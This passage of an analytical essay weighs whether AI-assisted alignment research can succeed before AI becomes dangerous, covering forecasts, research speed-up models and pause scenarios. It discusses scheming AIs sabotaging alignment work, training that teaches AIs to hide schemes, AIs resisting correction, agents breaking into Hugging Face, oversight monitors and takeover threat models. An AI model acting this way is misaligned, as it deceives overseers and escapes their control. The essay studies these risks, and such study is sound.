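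But "partial" can describe either an AI whose goals are partly right or research that makes an AI's goals more likely to be right enough. Rogero's argument applies only to the first meaning. Suppose an AI either schemes or doesn't, and has a 40 per cent chance of scheming. If work at U2 cuts that chance to 10 per cent, it removes three-quarters of the risk, even though the AI is never "partly aligned". Greenblatt's claim that more effort could substantially reduce the risk concerns the second meaning.

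Rogero's drum illustrates how easily people can overestimate such a reduction. If training teaches an AI to hide its schemes, the measured rate might fall from 40 to 10 per cent while the real rate stays the same.

### What evidence could settle

Tests can settle part of the dispute. Researchers can measure whether AI multiplies the amount of good experimental work on alignment and whether experts accept its answers to open questions. They can also compare its progress on alignment with its progress at hacking, persuasion and long-term planning. Yudkowsky's claim that the work itself is lethal would look much weaker if AI wrote alignment papers that experts valued while it still failed at most of the skills a takeover needs. D before U3 would look more likely if AI could break into almost any computer system but still wrote papers like those the reviewers rejected.

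We can't learn from these tests how much help is enough, because that depends on how hard alignment is. In a comment on Rogero's essay, Simon Lermen compared the problem to an excavation. If there is only sand, many ordinary workers can shovel it away, and AI at U2 would be a great help. If there is bedrock under the sand, the work requires breakthroughs of genius, and any amount of human-level labour may achieve little. Lermen thinks sand over bedrock is more likely than sand all the way down. In that case, AI could look very useful for years but help little with the breakthroughs that alignment requires.

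It also matters whether lessons from weak systems still apply to strong ones. In their 2021 conversation, Shah and Yudkowsky discussed an AI that learns good behaviour in situations where it is too weak to do damage and people can judge its answers. Yudkowsky expected its ability to carry over to dangerous situations, but not its willingness to accept correction. He argued that good plans for almost any goal tend to include preventing people from interfering. Shah saw no strong reason to expect either success or failure. Christiano thinks the problem as posed involves too large a leap, because developers can keep training an AI as its intelligence gradually rises.

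Developers could test some of this now. They could align a model with the best available methods, train it much further on unrelated tasks, and see whether the alignment lasts. The study of the ten failures did not include this test. If the alignment lasted through several generations of increasingly capable models, Christiano's view would gain a good deal of support, and if it kept breaking down, Yudkowsky's would. But the experiment would be safe only with models too weak to take over, and Yudkowsky expects the failure at the first model strong enough to do so.

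## Whether AI speeds up capabilities research before alignment research

AI could become useful for alignment well before it becomes dangerous and still leave people worse off. The companies that use AI for alignment research also use it for capabilities research, the work of making AI systems more able. If capabilities research speeds up first, the point at which AI becomes dangerous comes closer before alignment has gained anything. Carlsmith notes in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that the amount of time for alignment work still matters even if AIs do all of it.

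Suppose AI would reach D after ten years of capabilities research at today's pace, and AI can make either capabilities or alignment research ten times as fast.

| What speeds up tenfold | AI reaches D after | Alignment progress by then, in years at today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 years | 10 |
| Both at once | 1 year | 10 |
| Capabilities now, alignment two years later | 1 year | 1 |
| Alignment now, capabilities two years later | 2.8 years | 28 |

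If AI speeds up capabilities and alignment research equally, D arrives sooner, but the same amount of alignment progress happens before it. If the speed-up in alignment research comes a year or more after the one in capabilities research, nine-tenths of that progress is lost.

### Wehner's forecast

In a model he had posted by January 2026, Jan Wehner tried to forecast which areas of AI research would be the first to progress ten times as fast as today because of AI. He did not forecast when this would happen. The factor of ten was arbitrary, but he thought any factor between 2 and 30 would lead to roughly the same conclusions.

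Wehner compared five areas of safety research with five areas of capabilities research. He rated each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, where a high rating means that the factor makes the area easier to speed up. He then weighted the factors by how important he thought they were. To choose the ratings, he skimmed papers and read AI-written reports about the daily work in each area. He also counted papers on Google Scholar to judge how much training data existed, and had an AI model rate ten papers per area for how much insight they required. He asked Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT for ratings too. His judgement made up five-eighths of each final figure, and their ratings made up the rest.

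| Factor | Weight | A high rating means | Safety average | Capabilities average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | 2.5 | Researchers can easily tell whether something worked | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Computing power | 2.5 | Progress depends on labour more than on chips | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Insight | 1.5 | The work is mostly routine engineering | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Task length | 1.0 | The work consists of short tasks | 5.5 | 5.6 |
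| Company incentives | 0.5 | AI companies badly want to automate it | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Scheming | 0.4 | A scheming AI is unlikely to sabotage it | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Data | 0.2 | There are many papers and programs to learn from | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| Weighted average | | | 5.21 | 6.45 |

Alignment theory, which received the lowest score of all ten areas, shows how the calculation works. The weights add up to 8.6. With the factors in the order of the table, its score is

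(2.5 × 1.38 + 2.5 × 10 + 1.5 × 1.50 + 1.0 × 2.12 + 0.5 × 1.88 + 0.4 × 1.00 + 0.2 × 3.00) / 8.6 = 34.76 / 8.6 = 4.04

Agent scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks, scored highest at 7.35. The highest-scoring safety area was testing models for dangerous capabilities, at 5.93. The search for better algorithms for pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of a model's training, was the only capabilities area that scored lower than some safety areas. It scored 5.37 because its experiments need so many chips.

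Alignment theory gets 25 of its 34.76 points from needing very little computing power. Without that factor, its score falls to 1.60, the safety average falls to about 4.0, and the capabilities average rises to about 7.3. Low computing needs are therefore the only large advantage that safety research has in the model. If we leave out feedback instead, the averages are nearly equal, at 5.9 and 6.0. Wehner's result depends mainly on his view that poor feedback holds back safety research at least as much as a shortage of chips holds back capabilities research. The averages would be equal if computing power had a weight of about 5.4 instead of 2.5.

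The weighted average may also overrate alignment theory, because it lets a high rating on one factor make up for a low rating on another. Needing few resources doesn't help much if nobody can tell whether a theory is right. A weighted geometric mean, which penalises very low ratings, would reduce the score for alignment theory to about 2.7. It would also reduce the score for pre-training to about 4.6, since good feedback doesn't help much without chips for the next experiment.

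Wehner spent about a week on the question and warned that his conclusions were sensitive to the weights, which he was very uncertain about. He left out how easily researchers can divide the work among many AIs, where people would still slow the work down, and whether researchers would move to other areas. He acknowledged that better AI might speed up every area at nearly the same time. His scores can't settle this because they have no unit of time, so a gap between 5.21 and 6.45 could mean a month or five years.

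### Two objections to the model

One reader suspected that the scheming ratings had decided the result. The reader thought there was a good chance that AIs at this level wouldn't scheme, in which case alignment research might speed up as much as capabilities research. Wehner replied that feedback influenced him more than scheming did, and that removing the scheming factor wouldn't change his conclusion. The second point is correct, since the averages without it are 5.4 and 6.3. But he agreed that a more sophisticated model would treat worlds with and without scheming AIs separately, and the reader admitted to overlooking how little weight the factor had.

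The same reader's other objection was more damaging. Future AIs may do very well at tasks that take hours but fail at tasks that take months. To find out whether a new method has improved such an AI, capabilities researchers would have to give it long tasks and wait, perhaps a week, for the results. They would need to speed up these tests or find a quicker substitute. Safety researchers could still learn a lot from tasks that take minutes or hours.

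Wehner deferred to the reader on this but asked whether it applied to all capabilities research. It doesn't apply to pre-training, which researchers can judge by how well a model predicts text, or to efficiency work, which aims to make the same model cheaper, so nobody has to measure its abilities again. It could still apply to agent scaffolding, data generation and post-training, which is the training a model receives after it has learned to predict text. If feedback in those three areas became as poor as the average in safety research, capabilities research would still lead by 5.8 to 5.2, about half the original gap.

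The most direct test of an AI's safety would be to give it enough power to take over and see whether it did. That test is too dangerous to run, so researchers have to rely on substitutes, which is partly why safety research can use short tasks. The reader's objection holds only if those substitutes are good.

### Why alignment results are harder to judge

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that they are good enough. They distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, which have no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. People can see that a picture shows a bus even if they can't say exactly what makes it one. Human judgement of other fuzzy tasks is systematically flawed, and alignment research includes many such tasks.

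A capabilities researcher can train a model, run a benchmark, change the training and run the benchmark again. An alignment researcher has only substitutes for a benchmark, such as staged tests, signals inside the model and experiments on weaker models, and somebody has to judge how much they reveal.

The plan to have each AI help align the next could fail because the AIs sabotage the research, or because nobody finds a way to align the next model. In the second case, people would at least know they had failed. Bowkis and colleagues focus on a third failure, in which the research looks convincing and everyone wrongly believes it has succeeded.

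They expect this danger to grow as AI takes over more of the work. At first, people choose what to measure and put the evidence together. Later, agents invent the measures and write the safety assessments, while people act more like a funding body that reviews the results of its grants. A flaw in one of those measures would affect all the research that relies on it. Agents also make mistakes that people rarely would and that reviewers may not look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", for instance, revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested. A method for aligning superintelligence might also depend on arguments that people cannot follow.

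If nobody reads a piece of capabilities research carefully, researchers can still tell from the next model's scores whether it worked. Alignment research has no equally reliable check, so it could seem to speed up tenfold, with ten times as many papers and experiments, without getting any closer to a safe system. Reviewers already see very little of what AI agents do. At Anthropic, AI monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' activity a week as possibly harmful, and people read about 50 of them, according to Pistillo and colleagues.

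AI could also help people judge the work, for example by splitting a hard question into easier ones or by debating another AI in front of a human judge. According to Bowkis and colleagues, some of the easier questions would still require judgement calls that experts disagree about. Existing methods also don't include a way to combine uncertain answers that depend on one another.

Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that capabilities researchers face similar problems. An AI that cheats on coding tests causes them trouble too, and companies that want AI to design products or cure cancer must learn to evaluate work without a simple score. Their solutions might help alignment. But he worries that the solutions could come too late, because companies may automate AI research first and turn to sciences like biology only near the end of an intelligence explosion. Companies might also solve the problem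 by training AI on measurable tasks until its skills carry over to everything else. This could require much more powerful systems, which would be more likely to scheme.

A reader of Carlsmith's essay pointed out that a person can usually check an AI's claim that a paper is missing an important idea, but not its claim that nothing is missing. Carlsmith answered that this also applies to capabilities research, where an AI might fail to suggest a better model design. He is right, but overlooking a better design only slows progress, whereas overlooking a flaw in a safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system.

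### Failures that people can't retry

Carlsmith similarly argues that a company can try again after a failed training run, having lost time and money, but that people might not get another chance if there is a critical flaw in the argument that a model is safe.

Another reader credited Carlsmith with this point and took it further. Companies can ultimately judge capabilities by revenue, and later by how many chips and how much electricity the world produces. For alignment they have only human judgement, which may be wrong. The reader concluded that capabilities research may be easier to automate, and that no amount of work on automated alignment can remove this risk. The people least worried about the risk will push ahead fastest, so to the reader, laws or social pressure to slow them down seemed the only solution. Carlsmith basically agreed, and said it was very possible that capabilities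 research is inherently easier to automate.

In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, Charlie Griffin of the UK's AI Security Institute describes a company that wants an AI to be good at making money. The company could train it to trade with pretend money, to trade with real money, or to raise the value of a whole company by any legal means. Each method gives more direct feedback than the one before but carries more financial and legal risk. Even with the riskiest method, a reckless company could probably fail several times and learn from it. The equivalent for alignment would be to deploy a misaligned superintelligence, but nobody could adjust the training after the resulting catastrophe. Training an AI to write alignment research that human reviewers like would be safer, but the research they like may not be correct.

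Retrying is especially valuable when AI reduces the work each attempt takes. If a method has a 10 per cent chance of working and researchers can see whether it did, 22 independent attempts give them a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. If they get only one attempt, they need a method with a 90 per cent chance of working to have the same odds. AI labour can increase the number of attempts very quickly, but may take much longer to make a single attempt that reliable.

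However, most alignment failures so far have been recoverable. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, people regained control and changed their safeguards. Jan Leike argues in Transformer that researchers can develop safeguards step by step as the models develop, and another person quoted there thinks alignment is easier than expected because people can fail at it many times. These arguments hold for systems below D. The asymmetry is serious only for systems near or above D, and how serious it is there depends on whether the lessons from weaker models still apply.

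Conitzer is less reassured by recent experience. Leading models have shown several new kinds of safety failure in the past two years, and he isn't sure that anyone clearly anticipated them. If self-improving AI takes off, it may move too fast, and the judgements may be too difficult, for people to keep up. He calls relying on automated alignment research in that situation a "Hail Mary", although he thinks it would be better than nothing.

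### What would show whether they speed up together

Christiano thinks AI will speed up capabilities and alignment research together. This is plausible because both involve writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. If he is right, the second row of the table at the start of this section is closest to the truth.

METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic covers only capabilities research, and nobody has yet published a comparable figure for alignment. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers worked only on problems whose results could be scored, and *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* warns that their results may not extend to open-ended research. Even the scored work needs people to adapt the tests regularly, because the tests become too easy as models improve.

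The two AI-written papers that reviewers rejected slightly support Christiano's view. Only one was close to alignment, and the agents did badly on both, which suggests that AI is bad at open-ended research in general, not just at alignment. But capabilities researchers may be able to make a great deal of progress using only work that can be scored. If alignment researchers can't, AI's weakness at open-ended research would hold them back more.

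Some of the experiments Bowkis and colleagues propose could test this if researchers ran them in both fields. One is to give agents the notes and code from a half-finished research project whose outcome they haven't seen, and compare their work with what the human team did next. If agents did about as well on alignment projects as on capabilities projects, Christiano's view would look much stronger. Another is to hide errors in papers and count how many a second team finds with AI help. If the team missed far more errors in alignment papers, Wehner's low ratings for feedback would look justified. Researchers could also check whether alignment tests on today's models predict how their successors behave, for as long as the successors remain below D.

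Speeding up both fields equally might still not be enough. Griffin points out that progress in the two fields has no common unit, so "as fast as" isn't quite the right comparison. People need to have solved alignment for a given level of capability by the time AI reaches that level, and a tenfold speed-up could fall short if alignment starts far behind.

AI companies can influence whether capabilities or alignment research speeds up first. Wehner suggests they could give safety researchers a new model for a month before using it to improve capabilities. If the model made alignment research ten times as fast, that month would equal ten months at today's pace. He also wants researchers to turn more safety problems into ones with a measurable score, so that AI can work on them sooner. This would help only to the extent that the scores reflect what people care about. He warns that some tools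 built for safety research could speed up capabilities research too.

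## When each side expects the thresholds

Few forecasters give a date for U or D, but many give one for a milestone close to U or D. The closest milestone to U3, where AI does the whole research job, is AI that can replace the human researchers at an AI company. AI may reach that milestone before U3, since it could automate capabilities research before alignment research. The closest milestones to D are superintelligence and AI that could overthrow a government. Nearly all the early dates are based on the assumption that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

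### AI that replaces researchers

In a September 2026 post on research acceleration, OpenAI sets a target of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A target is weaker evidence than a forecast because it describes what a company is trying to do. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI will build its own successor without any human involvement at about 30 per cent by 2027 and about 60 per cent by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder. If it hasn't happened by the end of 2027, those odds imply about a 43 per cent chance that it happens in 2028 (30 divided by 70).

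According to Pistillo and colleagues, the leading AI companies expect that between 2027 and 2028 AI agents will be developing their successors with no human direction, review or authorisation. Whether this happens by then depends on what companies allow as well as on what AI can do. A company in a hurry might stop reviewing the work before AI reached U3, and a cautious one might keep people in charge long afterwards.

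Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to make this prediction testable and gives it about a 6 per cent chance of coming true.

The AI Futures Project has revised its dates several times, sometimes earlier and sometimes later. Its main milestone is now the Superhuman AI Researcher. A company that had this AI would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without any AI.

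| When | Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion | Median 2027 |
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion | Median 2028 |
| August 2025 | Kokotajlo | AGI | Median end of 2029 |
| December 2025 | The group's model | Full automation of coding | 3 to 5 years later than in its previous model |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI Researcher | 50% chance before 2029 |
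| November 2026 | All the authors of the update | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues later added a note to *AI 2027* (2025) explaining that 2027 was the single most likely year and that their medians were later, though people often assume 2027 was the scenario's central estimate. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander suggests reading it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

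*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains that the group moved its dates back in December 2025 largely because it had come to expect less help from AI before coding was fully automated. In August 2026, Eli Lifland and colleagues described their dates as only slightly shorter. Then METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November. Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

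Lifland and colleagues checked the new date in several ways. In the table, "research taste" means skill at choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue.

| Method | Date of the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much staff say AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the rise in the share of research that AI does at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
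| Extend the growth in AI's help per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the model's simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The methods agree quite closely, but they rely heavily on data from one company, so an error in those data could shift several of the dates together. The February date is the least reliable. It comes from simulations to which the model had assigned a very low probability, and in the median case AI's research taste already equalled a median researcher's in September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with the poor decisions Claude Opus 4.8 made in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, although stronger models have appeared since. The date also moved later when the group kept only simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May. Lifland and colleagues warn that they published in a hurry and may have made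 modelling errors, but they think such errors are very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little below 50 per cent. Unless there is a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks the move towards earlier dates is right, but worries that some people are taking it too far. He also complains that people should have made many of these revisions months ago.

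### AI that could take over

Lifland and colleagues also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that top-expert-dominating AI will arrive before 2028. This milestone could come after D, since an AI that can design such a system might already be able to put a misaligned successor in power. According to thezvi, Lifland is very worried that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. An OpenAI employee known as roon complained that some people use such phrases to mean human extinction and others to mean a gradual loss of influence. Thezvi thinks humanity is unlikely to pass the point of no return during 2027, but considers it a realistic possibility.

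In his latest forecast, from November 2026, Christiano sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years (Christiano 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals are in control, and that a person who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as someone trying to stop the US military. He thinks the odds would be about even if developers built AI in the fastest and easiest way they could. He warns that any such figure is a subjective opinion, because no model or set of past cases can supply one.

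In an interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development doesn't slow down (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He put the risk of a takeover in that year closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent. The takeover risk can be lower because developers might slow down, and because an AI capable of taking over might not try. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as saying that AI able to overthrow the government could plausibly be three, six or twelve months away, and that finding out is an urgent priority.

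Christiano reasons partly from mathematics, where he thinks AI produced more advances in October 2026 than people had made in the previous decade. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he thinks machine learning could see similar gains, although it is messier and depends more on computing power. He sees no evidence that progress will slow in the next four years, and he thinks the world could by then have billions of AIs that outperform the best humans at everything.

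Christiano is known as the leading advocate of slow takeoff, yet with these dates he now gives about a one-in-three chance to a development that would probably count as fast by his own test. His general picture has changed less than his dates. Mowshowitz thinks that, apart from the timing, Christiano could have described much the same world in 2016.

The dates also affect when he expects AI to help. According to Patel, Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and the hope is that AIs will work out a solution during the intelligence explosion. Much of the most valuable alignment work would then happen while AI was quickly approaching D.

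### Forecasters who expect a longer wait

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that better AI can keep improving itself with a roughly fixed supply of chips and data. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a discussion with Kokotajlo published in late November, Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 per cent. Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040.

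Their predictions for 2027 are easier to check against events. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots to do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Both think an intelligence explosion is likely enough that the world needs a plan for it.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the forecasts of short timelines rely on benchmarks that overstate AI's abilities. He used data on work inside AI companies to calculate the length of task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time. It was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusted for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 times longer for OpenAI, at about nine hours, and 41 times longer for Google, at about six hours.

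Such a large difference need not mean a long delay. If the length of real tasks doubled every four months, it would grow 33-fold in about 20 months. If it doubled every year, that would take five years. Naam thinks real tasks are on a slower path like the second, because the figure at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Some of the difference arises because METR times programmers with general skills, while an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. AI could also speed up research considerably by doing many short tasks. But Naam's data are a good reason to doubt that success on a nine-hour benchmark task means AI can take over a day of a researcher's work.

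The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs panels of experts and people with strong forecasting records ("superforecasters"), published much later dates in June 2026. Its median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year for it was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. If we treat the experts' medians as one person's view, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 40 per cent (half of 80 per cent), so the overall median is later than 2050. The definition of AGI is demanding, requiring AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

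Metaculus users expect AGI sooner. On 26 July 2026, the site's forecasts were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". According to Sarma and colleagues, Metaculus forecasts for such questions have gone from about 50 years away to about five. In the large survey of AI researchers, the median also moved from 2060 to 2047 in one year, and the date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116.

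Alliancy reported in September 2026 that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, does not consider large language models "a viable path" to human-level intelligence. If he is right, we can't learn much about when AI will reach D by extending these models' benchmark scores into the future, which is the method behind the early dates. It would also be unclear how much today's alignment research, which mostly studies language models, would help with whatever replaced them.

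### How earlier forecasts turned out

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with earlier predictions, including his own.

| Forecast | Prediction | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task length at 80% success, most forecasters on a panel | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 | Too slow |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July | Too slow |
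| Largest AI company's yearly revenue rate, *AI 2027* | $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion | Too slow |
| Score on the mathematics test FrontierMath, Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September | Too slow |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics, survey of over 1,000 AI researchers | About 2054 | Apparently September 2026, awaiting full validation | Too slow |
| Effects on economic output and employment, most forecasters | No large effects yet | No large effects yet | About right |

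Superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace of progress the most, and experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were usually a little too optimistic, and Todd found that things they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. *AI 2027* did well overall, with events moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. At that rate, something the scenario placed in April 2027, two years after its publication, would happen between the summer of 2027 and early 2028.

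The misses aren't independent, because the faster progress since 2024 continued, and anyone who had guessed it wouldn't was likely to be wrong about several measures at once. Todd attributes much of his own error to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether that pace would last. His $225 billion forecast for the industry's revenue at the end of 2026 may also prove too high.

We can't tell from these results when AI will reach U3 or D. Forecasters underestimated AI most on tests with clear answers, but they were right that the economy would continue much as before. Their record is a good reason to move late forecasts of measurable skills earlier. It is weaker evidence about conceptual alignment research or a takeover, where AI might lack a skill that these tests don't measure.

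### Why a date does not give the window

In his debates with Christiano, Ngo and Shah, Yudkowsky expected a fast takeoff, and he expected AI to be dangerous by the time it could do enough alignment work. But he doubted that anyone could use a smooth graph to predict when a dangerous ability would arrive. Joe Rogero at MIRI predicts that companies will go straight through any useful range of capability, also without giving a year. The date superintelligence arrives, whether 2027 or 2045, would therefore not prove either of them right or wrong.

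Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the 2021 discussions with Yudkowsky and Christiano, separates the question of when AI reaches a threshold from what happens afterward in a post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She imagines that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, and asks how many years of progress at the old human pace those fields would then make in each calendar year.

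On the classic fast view, software improves for months while physical technology hardly changes, and the resulting AI then invents in days or months what would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, AI must first automate the physical work of making chips and machines, so the same transformation takes years. Many sceptics expect research to speed up only modestly or not at all. People in all three groups can agree on 2028 as the date and still disagree about almost everything that matters for safety. Cotra thinks many people who worry little about extinction expect both an early date and a very slow takeoff.

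She also suspects that people with the earliest dates tend to use a milder definition of AGI, which makes the period between AGI and superintelligence look longer. Similar confusion can arise over superintelligence. Patel predicts that by 2030 AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap*. He calls this forecast "superintelligence by 2030" in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). Christiano's one-in-three chance is for stronger AI, so far ahead of people that they could hardly compete with it.

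Suppose two people expect AI to reach D in 2032. One expects U3 in 2027, which gives a five-year window. The other expects both levels in the same month. A third person expects D in 2060 because she thinks AI lacks an important idea that somebody will suddenly find then. Her window could be a few weeks long despite the 34-year wait. Cotra thinks people who expect a slower takeoff will usually expect the first milestone later too, but one doesn't follow from the other.

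In the table below, the proxy for U3 is AI that automates research or all cognitive work, and the proxy for D is superintelligence, top-expert-dominating AI or a takeover. The windows are inferred from each position, except where a forecaster gives no basis for one.

| Position | Expected date of U3 | Expected date of D | Implied window | What the position needs to be true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
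| AI Futures Project | 2027 | 35–65% chance before 2028 | Probably months | METR's estimate is right, and AI can keep improving software without many more chips |
| Christiano | No date, but AI already gives weaker help | One chance in three within a year of November 2026 | Longer from U1, perhaps months from U3 | AI speeds up machine learning much as it did mathematics |
| OpenAI | March 2028, as a target | No date | Unknown | The company meets its schedule, and its system can do alignment research as well |
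| Erdil | About 2040 for full automation | About a 20% chance before 2029, no median | Probably years | Progress depends on chips and data more than on AI labour |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | 2050, if AGI comes before 2100 | No date | Unknown | High benchmark scores come long before professional-level work |
| Yudkowsky and MIRI | No date | No date | None, or too short to use | The abilities needed to solve alignment also make AI dangerous |

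Even when someone gives a median date for each threshold, subtracting one from the other can be badly misleading. For example, a forecaster might consider three futures equally likely.

| Future | U3 | D | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year |
| Middle | 2030 | 2045 | 15 years |
| Late | 2050 | 2051 | 1 year |

The window lasts one year in two of the three futures, even though her median dates, 2030 for U3 and 2045 for D, are 15 years apart. To find out how long she expects the window to last, we would have to ask her for both dates within each future.

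## How much alignment work fits between the thresholds

AI may speed up alignment research during the window, so the window's length alone is a poor guide to how much research people can finish in it. Suppose alignment research runs at today's pace when AI reaches U, then doubles in speed every four months. That rate is an assumption. AI's time horizon has recently doubled about that often, but nobody has measured the doubling time for alignment research.

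After t months, research is 2^(t/4) times as fast as today. Adding up the speed over a window of W months gives the total work, in months at today's pace:

work = (4 / ln 2) × (2^(W/4) − 1)

For a one-year window, 2^(12/4) is 8 and 4 / ln 2 is about 5.8, so the total is 5.8 × (8 − 1), or about 40 months of work.

Some of the work may not speed up at all, such as careful review by people or waiting for a long test to finish. If that part makes up a fifth of today's work, research as a whole becomes 1 / (0.2 + 0.8 / 2^(t/4)) times as fast, which can never exceed five. The total is then

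work = (20 / ln 2) × ln(0.2 × 2^(W/4) + 0.8)

The table gives the results in years of work at today's pace. The last column shows what happens if the speed doubles once a year instead of every four months.

| Window | All work speeds up | A fifth of the work does not | All work speeds up, but only doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 1 year | 3.4 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 2 years | 30 | 6.3 | 4.3 |

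Half of the 30 years of work is done in the last four months, so a company that reached D four months earlier than expected would lose half the research it was counting on. The last column may be the most realistic. METR estimates that Anthropic's models improve about twice as fast as they did before October 2025, which is closer to one doubling a year than to three, and the estimate covers only capabilities research.

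These totals include any research that turns out to be wrong. If three in ten results are wrong and reviewers catch them, seven-tenths of the work remains. But if reviewers miss mistakes or sabotage, people might be better off with a smaller amount of work they could trust.

The formula also treats the length of the window as fixed, but AI that speeds up alignment research will probably speed up capabilities research too. Suppose D is two years of capabilities research away at today's pace, and both fields double their speed every four months. AI then reaches D in about nine and a half months, after two years' worth of alignment work at today's pace. If a fifth of alignment work can't speed up but all capabilities research can, that total falls to a year and a half. To get 30 years of work out of a two-year window, people would have to hold capabilities research back while AI sped up alignment.

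### What a pause could buy

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modelled such choices in a series of papers from late 2026. In Gan's scenario, a company working at full speed takes 18 months to get from the Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI. The company uses half of its computing power for capabilities research, 5 per cent for safety research and 45 per cent for customers.

Danger comes from two sources. Each month of running a capable model carries some risk, and so does each step up to a stronger one, however slowly the company takes it. Safety research builds up knowledge, S, which reduces both risks:

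danger per month = (h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

Here h is the danger of running the current model and k is the danger of each unit of progress. If the danger adds up to H over the whole takeoff, the probability that humanity permanently loses control is 1 − e^(−H).

In a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the risk is 75 per cent at full speed and 40 per cent if the government limits how much risk companies may take. Gan uses both figures and models the limit as a 12-month pause at the start. For both figures to hold, a month of safety research at the usual 5 per cent share must remove 8.3 per cent of all later danger.

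He then considers a 12-month pause in which the company moves its computing power from capabilities to safety. Safety knowledge grows 2.16 times as fast as usual, so the year removes about 89 per cent of the later danger. H falls from 1.39 to about 0.16, including a little danger during the pause, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 15 per cent. These figures assume the company then follows its original path a year late. In another version, the pause starts after six weeks and the company then uses its full research share. It can go faster because it has more chips by then, and the risk is 20 per cent.

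At full speed, three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. A pause that begins after about month 17 raises the risk, because the company would be running an already dangerous model and little later danger would be left for new knowledge to prevent. If safety research achieves nothing, even a steady slowdown raises the risk, because the company spends longer with each dangerous model. In that case, limiting capabilities research to 7.7 per cent of computing power would add 5.4 percentage points to the risk.

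Gan also asks whether a regulator could promise both a cap on the danger in any month and a delay of no more than a year. In his scenario, the final model would be 57 times too dangerous without safety research, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. A company that used all its computing power for safety would need 2.9 months for each halving, or about 17 months in total, and it has at most 30. If safety research is less than about 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, the work would take more than 30 months, and the regulator could not keep both promises under any policy.

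One policy that comes close to that limit is for the company to spend a year entirely on safety while its computing power quadruples. It can then match its original capabilities research with an eighth of its chips instead of half, and use all the rest for safety. The policy keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, and at 69 per cent it leaves a risk of 8 per cent. But customers would get nothing for two and a half years, which no company is likely to accept voluntarily.

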